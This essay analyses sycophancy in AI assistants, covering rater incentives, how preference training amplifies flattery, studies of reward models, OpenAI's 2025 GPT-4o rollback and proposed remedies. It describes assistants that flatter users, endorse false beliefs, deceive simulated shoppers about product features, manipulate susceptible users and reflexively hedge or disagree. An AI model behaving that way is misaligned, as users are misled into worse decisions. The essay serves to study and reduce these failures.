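Some users do seem to have wanted praise for its own sake. In an interview released that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that after earlier changes had made ChatGPT less of a yes-man, some users asked for the old style back because nobody in their lives had ever supported them or told them they were doing a good job. These users apparently knew what the old style was like and valued it anyway.

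Other users had different reasons for wanting GPT-4o back. Its style suited some kinds of creative writing, and people had built working habits around it. OpenAI had also removed it without warning, and people often object to losing something they would not have sought out. On its first day, GPT-5 seemed less capable than it was because of a fault in the system that set how much effort went into each question. Someone who wrote "bring back 4o" could have had any of these reasons.

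The protesters were also a small, self-selected part of ChatGPT's audience, then about 700 million people a week. Users who preferred GPT-5's blunter manner had no reason to campaign for it. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, since free users could not select it and paying users had to pick it from a menu. But with so few users choosing it, most people probably did not miss it badly.

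GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed in both manner and verdicts, so a user could have missed GPT-4o's warmth and still been willing to hear that her business plan would fail. OpenAI could have tested which difference mattered by offering the same users two assistants, one as warm as GPT-4o but stricter in its verdicts and the other as reserved as GPT-5 but more lenient, and seeing which they asked to keep.

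## What do raters' preferences teach an AI model about giving verdicts?

A company learns whether users want an assistant back only after removing it. During training, it relies on ratings of individual answers. Paid raters compare two answers to someone else's question, while users press thumbs up or thumbs down on answers to their own questions, and those answers may contain verdicts about them.

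Suppose a writer asks whether her story is ready, and one answer wrongly says it is while another correctly says it isn't. A stranger comparing the answers has no pride at stake, but he may read the story quickly and miss the problem with its ending. The writer has missed it too, or she would have fixed it, and she also hopes to hear that the story is ready. Users do have the advantage of knowing what they left out. Someone who asks about a quarrel, for example, can more easily tell than a stranger can when a verdict is based on a false idea of what happened.

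The evidence on doctors, teachers and quiz scores suggests that strangers will choose correct verdicts when errors are easy to see, but less often as errors get harder to spot. It also suggests that users will prefer favorable verdicts more strongly than strangers do, especially on their own conduct or ability, and will withdraw some of their approval once they know the outcome. Researchers have tested the prediction about strangers directly, and the one about learning the outcome in a simulated shop and, more loosely, in real conversations. The evidence comparing users with strangers is indirect, because it comes from datasets that also differ in other ways.

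But strangers can prefer good news too. The cancer patients in Houston preferred the optimistic doctor even though they were watching someone else's consultation. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) add that a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. They conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the questions produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent raters, but they do not test this.

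### When the flattering answer wins

Developers often build reward models on the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score. An answer that scores x points higher than another wins the comparison with probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance.

Let b be how strongly a rater favors good news, a be the weight the rater puts on accuracy, and d be the probability that the rater notices the error in the flattering answer. The rater then prefers the flattering answer to the correct one with probability σ(b − ad).

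| Pull of good news (b) | Weight on accuracy (a) | Chance of noticing the error (d) | Flattering answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 35% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 48% |
| 1 | Any | 0 | 73% |

In the first two rows, the rater cares about accuracy twice as much as about good news, yet she still picks flattery most of the time if she notices only 30% of errors. She picks it less often if she cares more about accuracy or is less drawn to good news, and we would expect a stranger to be less drawn to it. But a rater who never notices errors picks flattery 73% of the time, however much she values accuracy.

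The formula treats a 30% chance of noticing the error as if every rater noticed 30% of it. If each rater instead sees the whole error or misses it, flattery wins 59% of the time in the first row and 36% in the second, so the simplification makes little difference here.

### How training enlarges a small advantage

A reward model that learns perfectly from the rater in the first row will score flattery 0.4 points above the correct answer. The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. KL divergence measures that movement, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training reaches its ideal end point, it multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(gap/β).

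With a light penalty (β = 0.1), a gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of flattery by e^4, or about 55. An assistant that started out flattering the writer half the time would end up doing so about 98% of the time. With β = 1, it would do so only 60% of the time, the same rate at which the rater chose flattery. The rater's mild preference determines the direction of the change, and the light penalty makes the change much larger.

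The same calculation predicts less flattery when errors are easy to see. The rater who notices 80% of errors scores flattery 0.6 points below the correct answer, so training with β = 0.1 would reduce flattery from 50% to about 0.25%. An assistant could therefore become very reliable on mistakes that raters catch but very unreliable on those they miss.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, training increases sycophancy exactly when agreement with a user's false belief tends to go with a high value of e^(reward/β) among the answers the original model would give. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so 0.1 here is 10 in their paper.) The increase also depends on how often the original model agrees. If it agrees very rarely, training has little to amplify. With the numbers above, 1% is not rare enough, since a model that flattered that often would reach about 36%. One that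 flattered 0.1% of the time would reach about 5%.

They also show that a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the result as training gets stronger. Suppose that eight in ten flattering answers contain subtle errors and score 0.4 above a correct answer, while the other two contain glaring errors and score 4.6 below it. Raters would choose the correct answer in about 52% of comparisons, and the average flattering answer would score worse. Very gentle training would make flattery slightly rarer. But training with β = 0.1 would eliminate the glaring flattery and make the subtle kind so common that the assistant would flatter about 98% of the time. A developer who knew only that raters preferred correct answers overall would not expect this.

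Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and for each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions.

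The reward models favored correction on the remaining questions, which were the majority. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. As the number of answers grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. But these were questions of fact, and a reward model might score verdicts on someone's story or marriage differently.

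Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, using the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing. In the even-split example, the penalty would be 0.4, equal to the advantage the rater gave flattery. They did not test this in training. The correction also requires software that can reliably detect agreement, including agreement that an assistant expresses only by omission.

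### What predicted raters' choices

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large analysis of this bias in preference data. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 labeled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal.

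Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of whether raters preferred it, though not always the best. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%. That increase corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. If a model initially gave two such answers equally often, idealized training with β = 0.1 would make it give the preferred one about 92% of the time.

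In comparisons set aside for testing, these estimates predicted raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. But a language model assigned the labels, and features such as agreement and friendliness often go together, so the analysis cannot show what a rater had in mind.

In a second test, the researchers directly measured how often flattering answers beat correct ones. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The flattering answer agreed with the user, and was highly persuasive because the researchers had picked it from 4,096 attempts. They compared it with either a bare correction or one that explained why the user was wrong.

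The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These percentages describe the reward model, not people. The 95% is also partly due to the flattering answer being polished and the bare correction terse.

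Crowdworkers, who did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, compared only the flattering answers with the explained corrections. They generally preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This decline fits the prediction that strangers reward flattery when they can't tell that it is wrong, and it suggests that collecting more ratings from non-experts would not solve the problem.

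Optimizing Claude's answers against the reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues picked the answer the reward model scored highest out of up to 32, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, its feedback on an argument came to depend more on whether the user said they liked the argument. That kind of sycophancy is the most worrying for a writer who wants a verdict on her story.

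A later test with a different reward model did not find the same effect. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that the open model Starling-LM gave more positive feedback on 70% of poems when the user said they liked the poem. But it was only slightly more sycophantic than the model it was trained from, and its reward model did not appear to encourage this behavior. The reward model was trained on preferences generated by a language model, so the result is weak evidence about human raters.

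### Raters who asked the question themselves

If pride affects ratings, people should favor agreement more when they asked the question themselves, especially when they are wrong about their own behavior. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three datasets and found some support for this. For different kinds of user claims, they calculated how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

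| The user's claim | Crowdworkers playing the user | Website visitors rating answers to their own questions | Annotators in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

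The figures are percentage points. Crowdworkers and website visitors favored agreement equally when the user was right about a fact and agreement was appropriate. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the crowdworkers' preference for agreement nearly disappeared, while the visitors' was at its strongest. So the visitors did not just like agreement more in general.

Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the tilt toward agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among the visitors but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers. People who have a serious problem may want more reassurance, while those only imagining one may become more careful.

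Other differences could produce the same pattern. The website's visitors usually compared answers from two different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other respects. The groups saw different questions, and an AI grader decided which claims were valid. A cleaner test would have users rate two answers to their own questions and then ask strangers to rate the same pairs.

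Even if only a few users reward flattery, a model may learn to treat those users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on simulated users, including a small group whose approval the models could win by harmful means. The results suggest that a model can learn to manipulate those users, so a company that checks only the model's average behavior could miss the problem.

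### Approval of conversations that may harm users

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users show which answers people reward when they asked the question themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for conversations with Claude that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions. In some, Claude endorsed a user's theory of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. Such cases are rare. The most common severe kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

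The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms. This held in every subject area they checked, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones doesn't fully explain it.

When there were signs that the harm had happened, approval was still above average if users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average if they had acted on the assistant's words, for example by sending a former partner a message it had drafted. Some of these users wrote that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me".

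This pattern resembles the difference between immediate and hindsight ratings, though the method produces part of it. The classifiers often recognized a harmful action because the user expressed regret, and people who express regret naturally give lower ratings. The approval from people with false beliefs is more informative, since most showed no sign of knowing that anything had gone wrong and had not yet seen an outcome that could correct their rating.

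We also don't know how these users would have rated a more cautious answer to the same message. Users who choose to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may differ from those who don't.

A reward model did not fully reflect users' approval. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers of this kind, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The selection did not much change how common harmful answers were. Apparently, Anthropic's reward model neither strongly favored such answers nor reliably penalized them.

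### Letting raters see how things turn out

Immediate ratings reward good news whether or not it is true, so one remedy is to collect ratings later. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice to get better data is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes instead. In their shopping experiment, training worked as follows:

1. A simulated customer who needs a certain feature talks to a chatbot. The chatbot can see what each product offers, but the customer cannot.
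2. The customer decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A language model reveals whether the product has the feature.
4. The simulated customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one. These choices become the preference data.

The standard method skips the third step. Trained this way, the chatbot learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. As training went on, satisfaction ratings rose while customers' actual results got worse.

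The two chatbots also led real people to different choices. Of those who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% for the one trained with simulated outcomes. On a scale where an unsuitable purchase counts as −1, no purchase as 0 and the cheapest suitable product as 1, the first group averaged −0.16, which is worse than if they had all bought nothing, and the second averaged 0.43.

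The simulation does not have to be perfectly accurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the user. Suppose a simulated editor is too harsh and rejects half of all good stories. The assistant would gain nothing by telling writers that bad stories are ready, since that encouragement would not affect the simulated editor's decisions. But the simulation could still teach the assistant to be too pessimistic.

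Shopping is also an easy case, because developers can check the chatbot's answer against a table of features. To check a verdict on the writer's work, they would need a model that could predict an editor's decision. If that model missed the same problem with her ending that raters missed, it would simulate an acceptance letter and reinforce the mistake. Some outcomes also take years to appear, as with the teachers whose effects on students showed up only in later courses.

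### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave a rare description of how a change to its training signals can go wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

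OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT‑4o update within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, better use of the assistant's memory of users, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

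Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

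The trial with users was unlikely to expose the problem, because OpenAI judged the results partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a company trains a model to earn thumbs up, getting more of them is poor evidence that the model's verdicts are correct.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish figures for the effect of each change. It described user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift, not as its only cause. The episode supports the theory that users' immediate ratings can reward flattery, but it does not show how much of the flattery came from those ratings. It also shows that other signals can limit the effect of such a preference, since earlier versions had been less sycophantic.

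OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavior problems block a launch even when users reacted well. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but that might not be enough. In the three-week experiment described earlier, people kept rating a sycophantic assistant highly, so later satisfaction ratings can still fail to reveal a false verdict unless users have learned how things turned out.

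### Does flattery come from somewhere else?

Developers usually train a model on raters' preferences after two earlier stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It then learns to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is already present by the end of this second stage.

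They tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage. One of their three tests measures social sycophancy, which includes validating users, accepting their assumptions and avoiding direct advice. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | After pretraining | After instruction training | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
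| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Instruction training accounts for most of the increase in sycophancy. Preference training raised it in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Two of the tests measured whether models echoed users' opinions and whether they abandoned correct answers under pressure. The largest increase after instruction training came from OLMo 3's final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers rather than training on raters' preferences or examples. After that stage, the model echoed users' opinions 11.7 points more often.

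These results are strong evidence that preference data doesn't cause all sycophancy, but they don't rule out that it causes some. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the instruction data came from larger models that had already been through preference training. If human ratings had made those models sycophantic, the smaller ones could have become sycophantic by imitating them. In all three preference datasets, the chosen answers were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. And the largest commercial models may differ from models this small.

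Automated graders may also teach a model to agree with users. Developers increasingly have a language model score answers against written criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that well-meant criteria can reward agreement. When they asked Claude Opus to write criteria for "social harmony", it instructed graders to favor answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. They also trained a small model on 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria promoted those values and 36.9% when they promoted the opposite. For 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

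An assistant can also become more agreeable after training. In tests of 14 models by the same team, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were apparently adapting to the user.

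Raters' preferences could have removed a model's sycophancy even if they did not create it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and argued that a reward model that strongly penalized flattery should have removed it during training. In the example with β = 0.1, raters who noticed 80% of errors would reduce flattery from 75% of answers to less than 1%. In the three open models, however, preference training changed social sycophancy scores by no more than four points in either direction.

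## How should an AI assistant assess someone who may prefer good news?

Developers can change how an assistant forms and delivers its verdicts, and users can change how they ask for them. A stricter assistant is not necessarily more accurate, so developers have to measure accuracy and leniency separately to know whether a change works.

### Measuring accuracy and leniency

The obvious way to check an AI evaluator is to compare its verdicts with those of experts on the same work, but how often they agree doesn't show how well it distinguishes good work from bad. Suppose experts give three essays a 2, a 3 and a 4 out of 5, and an assistant gives them a 3, a 4 and a 5. The assistant never gives the same score as the experts, but it ranks the essays in the same order, and anyone who knows about the extra point can subtract it. Another assistant gives all three essays a 3, so it agrees with the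 experts a third of the time even though its scores don't separate the essays at all.

Agreement also depends on the mix of good and weak work in the test. An assistant that praises every good draft and 80% of weak ones is correct 60% of the time if half the drafts are good, but 92% of the time if 90% are good, as they might be in a selective writing course. How often it praises weak work is therefore more informative than how often it is right overall.

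Leniency does the most harm when it depends on the user, because a writer can't correct for it if she doesn't know whether she received it. Researchers can detect such leniency without experts by submitting the same work twice with different remarks. Naveed and Fain did this and found that claiming to have written the work usually made the feedback kinder.

An AI assistant can be good at finding faults and still be lenient. In the Princeton course described earlier, experts generally preferred comments that teaching assistants wrote with AI drafts, because those comments were more specific. But a person had decided the grade before the AI drafted the comments. An AI assistant that lists five real problems with a story may still call it ready if it gives them too little weight.

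Newer models flatter less, though the improvement is uneven. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. They checked the replies for nine kinds of behavior, including unsolicited praise and going along with claims that are wrong or questionable. xAI's Grok-3 failed 67.3% of all checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. The failure rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus models fell only from 30.8% to 28.6% between February and September 2026. Letting models reason for longer before replying did not help.

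Across all 26 models, 54% of replies failed the check for unsolicited praise. The researchers kept only messages that at least one of three older models had already failed on, so this figure doesn't measure how often models flatter people in everyday use. Most of the messages were also casual chat, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would grade an essay.

Assistants are also more lenient on some subjects than others. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. In both, the assistant usually has only the user's side and little to check it against.

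### What lenient praise costs

Suppose again that half of all drafts are good. Submitting a good draft is worth 10 to the writer, submitting a weak one is worth −10, and revising is worth 0. An assistant praises every good draft and some share of the weak ones. The writer submits when the assistant praises her draft and revises when it doesn't.

| Share of weak drafts it praises | Chance that a praised draft is good | Her average payoff |
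|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 56% | 1 |
| 50% | 67% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 91% | 4.5 |
| 0% | 100% | 5 |

Out of 100 drafts, the assistant in the second row praises all 50 good ones and 40 of the 50 weak ones. Only 50 of the 90 praised drafts (56%) are good, so she learns almost nothing from its praise. If it praised all the good drafts but only five of the weak ones, 50 of the 55 praised drafts (91%) would be good.

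The lenient assistant's verdict can become worthless when mistakes do more harm. If she loses 15 instead of 10 by submitting a weak draft, a 56% chance of success is too low to justify submitting, and she should revise even after the lenient assistant praises her. Since she would revise whatever it told her, she gains nothing by asking. The stricter assistant would still be worth 4.25 to her.

Leniency does the most harm when good work is rare. If only 20% of drafts are good, a draft praised by the lenient assistant has a 24% chance of being good, compared with 71% if the praise comes from the stricter assistant, which praises only a tenth of weak drafts. Asking several lenient assistants helps if they make different mistakes. If half of drafts are good, five favorable verdicts would then raise the chance that a draft is good from 50% to 75%. But if all five assistants miss the same problem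 with the draft's ending, the last four verdicts add no information.

An assistant can also criticize too freely. If it finds fault with every weak draft and 80% of good ones, a draft it criticizes still has a 44% chance of being good, and its criticism is as uninformative as the lenient assistant's praise. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic now add small objections whether or not a claim deserves them, though he considers this less bad than GPT-4o's flattery. His post is one user's impression and doesn't count how often this happens, but a developer who measured only flattery would not notice the problem.

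### Agreeing on strictness beforehand

An assistant can ask the writer how strict to be before it reads her story. She then chooses while she is thinking about what she needs, and the assistant doesn't have to guess from her mood. The Dutch hospital portal similarly had patients set the delay for their results in advance, and nearly all were willing to choose.

Naveed and Fain's assistant kept far more correct answers under pressure when instructed to put accuracy first than the default version did. It still tended to be more lenient when users said they liked the work, so a strict setting reduces this kind of leniency without removing it.

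The wording of the request probably matters too. A user who writes "Tear this apart" shows which verdict she expects, just as she would by writing "I really like it." All four assistants in Naveed and Fain's study became harsher when users expressed dislike, and an assistant that invents faults because a user asked for brutality is still telling her what she wants to hear. She would do better to name a standard, such as whether the editor of a particular magazine would accept the story and why.

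A strictness setting can also conflict with what the writer wants later. OpenAI discusses a similar conflict in its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October 2026 versions, recounts the example of a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to place the order without comment or to refuse. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. An assistant could ask the writer the same question if she had requested strict verdicts in spring and begged for a kind one in autumn.

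Developers also have to decide what to do when a user chooses strictness and then gives the strict verdict a thumbs down. Among the cancer patients in Houston, a stated preference for realism did not predict how they rated the realistic doctor. A developer who trains on the user's thumbs down would gradually undo her choice. Letting her change the setting whenever she likes, without treating each low rating as a request to change it, would be safer.

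### Fixed standards and hidden authors

A rubric is a written list of criteria that an evaluator applies to every piece of work. If one criterion is whether the story establishes everything its ending depends on, the assistant can't as easily base a favorable verdict on good dialogue. The writer can also see which criterion her story failed and dispute it.

However, a rubric can itself be lenient. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that criteria a model wrote to promote "social harmony" included instructions to favor answers that avoid corrections. Someone who knows the field should therefore check the criteria, preferably by testing whether work that experts have rejected scores low.

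Another weakness is that "good" has no fixed meaning. To address this, the assistant can compare the writer's story with one that the magazine accepted and one that it rejected. If it overrates all three equally, the error doesn't affect the comparison. But the examples have to suit the purpose. Critics of Harvard's limit on A grades point out that excellent work can rank low in an exceptional class, and a publishable story could likewise look weak beside three prizewinners.

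The generosity cancels out only if the assistant doesn't know which story is hers. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that hiding this helps, since the default version's feedback changed little when users said they had not written the work. The writer can leave out who wrote the story and how she feels about it, without denying that it is hers. She can also start a conversation where the assistant can't access its memory of her, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user made most models more agreeable.

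If the assistant isn't told who wrote a story, it can't take account of the writer's experience or what she has already tried. A developer could avoid this by splitting the job between two copies of the model. One would judge the story without any information about the writer. The other would have that information and explain the verdict to her, but couldn't change it.

Anonymity helps much less when the user asks about a quarrel, because the user still chooses which facts to include. A man can describe a fight with his sister as a dispute between two strangers, so that the assistant won't know which one he is. But if he leaves out that he had promised to visit and forgot, which his sister might have mentioned, the assistant can't take it into account, however impartial it is.

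### Delivering an unwelcome verdict

Once the assistant has reached a verdict, it should usually give it before any encouragement. A writer who first reads four paragraphs praising her dialogue may think the story is ready before she reaches the verdict. Castagnetti and Schmacker's participants often chose feedback in which bad news stood out less, so a reader who wants to miss the verdict will do so if the assistant makes it easy to miss.

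That experiment varied how visible the bad news was, not whether it came before or after praise. A direct test would give people the same verdict and the same praise, vary the order, and ask them a few days later what the verdict had been. Their ratings would be a poor substitute, since they might prefer to hear the praise first because it softens the news.

The case for pairing criticism with a next step is stronger. In Wisniewski and colleagues' review, feedback was more useful when it explained what to do, and the people who welcomed criticism in Abi-Esber and colleagues' experiments could act on it. For the writer, "the ending doesn't work" is less useful than "mention the letter in the second scene, so that the reader remembers it when it arrives".

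A suggestion can also hide the verdict. "You might consider introducing the letter earlier" sounds optional, so a hopeful writer may decide that her story is ready apart from a few possible refinements. The assistant should tell her that the story isn't ready, and then explain what would make it ready.

Some work can't be fixed, and an assistant that always suggests a fix implies otherwise. If a man plans to open a third café on a street that barely supports two, advice on his menu would only prolong the project. It might be more useful to suggest that he look at other streets or find out what it would cost him to stop now.

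### Asking again once the outcome is known

Developers can use hindsight ratings to check an assistant as well as to train it. But they have to choose the question carefully, since cancer patients gave lower ratings to the honest doctor as well as the optimistic one after a bad outcome. Annoyance is less likely to affect a user's answer to "Did the editor accept the story?" than to "How satisfied are you now?"

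A developer who knows the outcomes can score forecasts directly. Suppose the assistant forecasts the chance that the editor will accept a story, and its penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with acceptance counted as 1 and rejection as 0. If the true chance is 20%, an honest forecast of 20% has an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. A flattering forecast of 80% has an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.52. Forecasting the true chance gives the lowest average penalty, so the assistant scores worse on average if it is too favorable or too pessimistic.

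Reported outcomes are not a fair sample, though, because people who follow discouraging advice never find out whether it was right. Suppose 100 writers consult an assistant, 50 of them have good drafts, and it approves only the ten best. All ten get published, so the assistant appears to have a perfect record. The other 40 writers with good drafts never submit them, so its mistakes don't appear in that record. To catch these mistakes, a developer could ask an editor to read a random sample of the unsubmitted stories, or follow up with writers who ignored the assistant and submitted anyway. Those writers may differ from the rest, since people who ignore advice often know something the adviser doesn't.

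### Should the amount of flattery depend on the user?

Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubt the premise of all these remedies, that less flattery is better for everyone. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project in which Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are testing whether the best level of sycophancy differs from person to person. They distinguish verbal sycophancy (flattery, reassurance and a pleasing tone) from numerical sycophancy, in which the model moves its answer away from the facts and toward what the user already believes.

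The team is first measuring both kinds of sycophancy in leading models. It then observes how far people's opinions shift when they use assistants with different levels of sycophancy, and whether they make better decisions. The researchers vary how people interact with the assistant independently of how it responds, and they use both kinds of sycophancy to vary the responses. They also ask participants how confident they are at the start and how much sycophancy they notice. The experiment is still under way, so for now the case for tailoring rests on arguments.

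The best of these is about reliance. Some people trust an assistant too much, and others dismiss it even when it is right. Raux compares sycophancy to the way a friend speaks, since kindness makes some people more willing to listen while others need a direct answer. A company might make its assistant more verbally sycophantic for an unconfident new employee and less so for an experienced manager who wants only the facts. Beginners and experts also seek different feedback from people.

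This argument is about delivery, so a developer can accept it without letting the assistant's verdict change. The assistant can tell both the new employee and the manager that a proposal has the wrong budget, and remind the new employee that most first proposals do. Even verbal sycophancy has risks. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred an agreeable assistant for its validation and became slightly less satisfied with their social lives. But if the verdict is right, the new employee can at least act on a correct budget.

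Numerical sycophancy is harder to defend, though one can make a case for it. Suppose a writer thinks her story has an 80% chance of acceptance, but the true figure is 20%. If the assistant tells her 20%, she finds it absurd and moves only a tenth of the way, to 74%. If it tells her 50%, she takes it seriously and moves halfway, to 65%, so the false answer brings her closer to the truth. The MIT researchers similarly raise the possibility that sycophancy could help fight misconceptions.

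But although the false answer made her belief more accurate, it doesn't change her decision. She submits a story whenever she thinks its chances are better than even, so she would submit at 65% just as she would at 74%. A more trusting writer, who believes whatever the assistant tells her, would have revised her story if told 20%, but sees no reason to when told 50%. If either writer discovers that the assistant adjusts its numbers to suit her, she has reason to doubt every number it gives. Explaining why the chance is 20% might move the skeptical writer further, without misleading the trusting one.

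People who want praise can also ask for it. Huang and colleagues count praise as flattery only when it is unsolicited, and they let an informed adult override each of their requirements, for example by asking for role-play. On this view, if a writer types "Cheer me up, I've had a terrible week with this story" and the assistant praises her persistence, the answer isn't sycophantic, because she knows why it is being nice. But if she asks whether the story is ready, she is no longer asking for praise of it, and going along with her belief that it is ready would fail their separate requirement about deference.

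A user's request is a better basis for tailoring feedback than the assistant's guess about her. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, it promised people more control over ChatGPT's behavior, and some companies now offer a menu of personalities. A user who picks "encouraging" knows what she has chosen. But if a model infers from her messages that she is fragile and becomes more lenient without telling her, she will mistake its praise for an independent opinion. Raux notes that developers reveal little about how they adjust sycophancy in leading models, which makes it difficult for users to tell whether a model is following their choice or an inference about them.

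### When someone would rather not know

A user may not want a verdict. Medicine recognizes a right not to know, and some of the reasons for it apply to a story or a business. If a writer has already submitted her manuscript, learning that the ending fails would spoil the weeks of waiting and change nothing. If she is halfway through a novel, an accurate estimate of its chances might make her abandon a book she would have been glad to finish. An assistant that judges her work uninvited overrides a reasonable decision that was hers to make.

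To respect that wish, the assistant should keep its verdict to itself rather than falsely tell her the story is ready. If she asks for help with her commas, it can correct them. If she then asks whether the story is good, she has changed her mind, and the assistant should tell her or check that she really wants to hear.

Her claim is weaker when other people bear the consequences. The writer risks a rejection, but someone who borrows his parents' savings for a café risks their retirement. Quarrels nearly always affect someone else too. Cheng and colleagues' participants were less willing to apologize after an approving reply, which left people outside the conversation worse off. An assistant that helps a man polish an angry message to his sister without mentioning that he broke his promise to her protects his feelings but is unfair to her.

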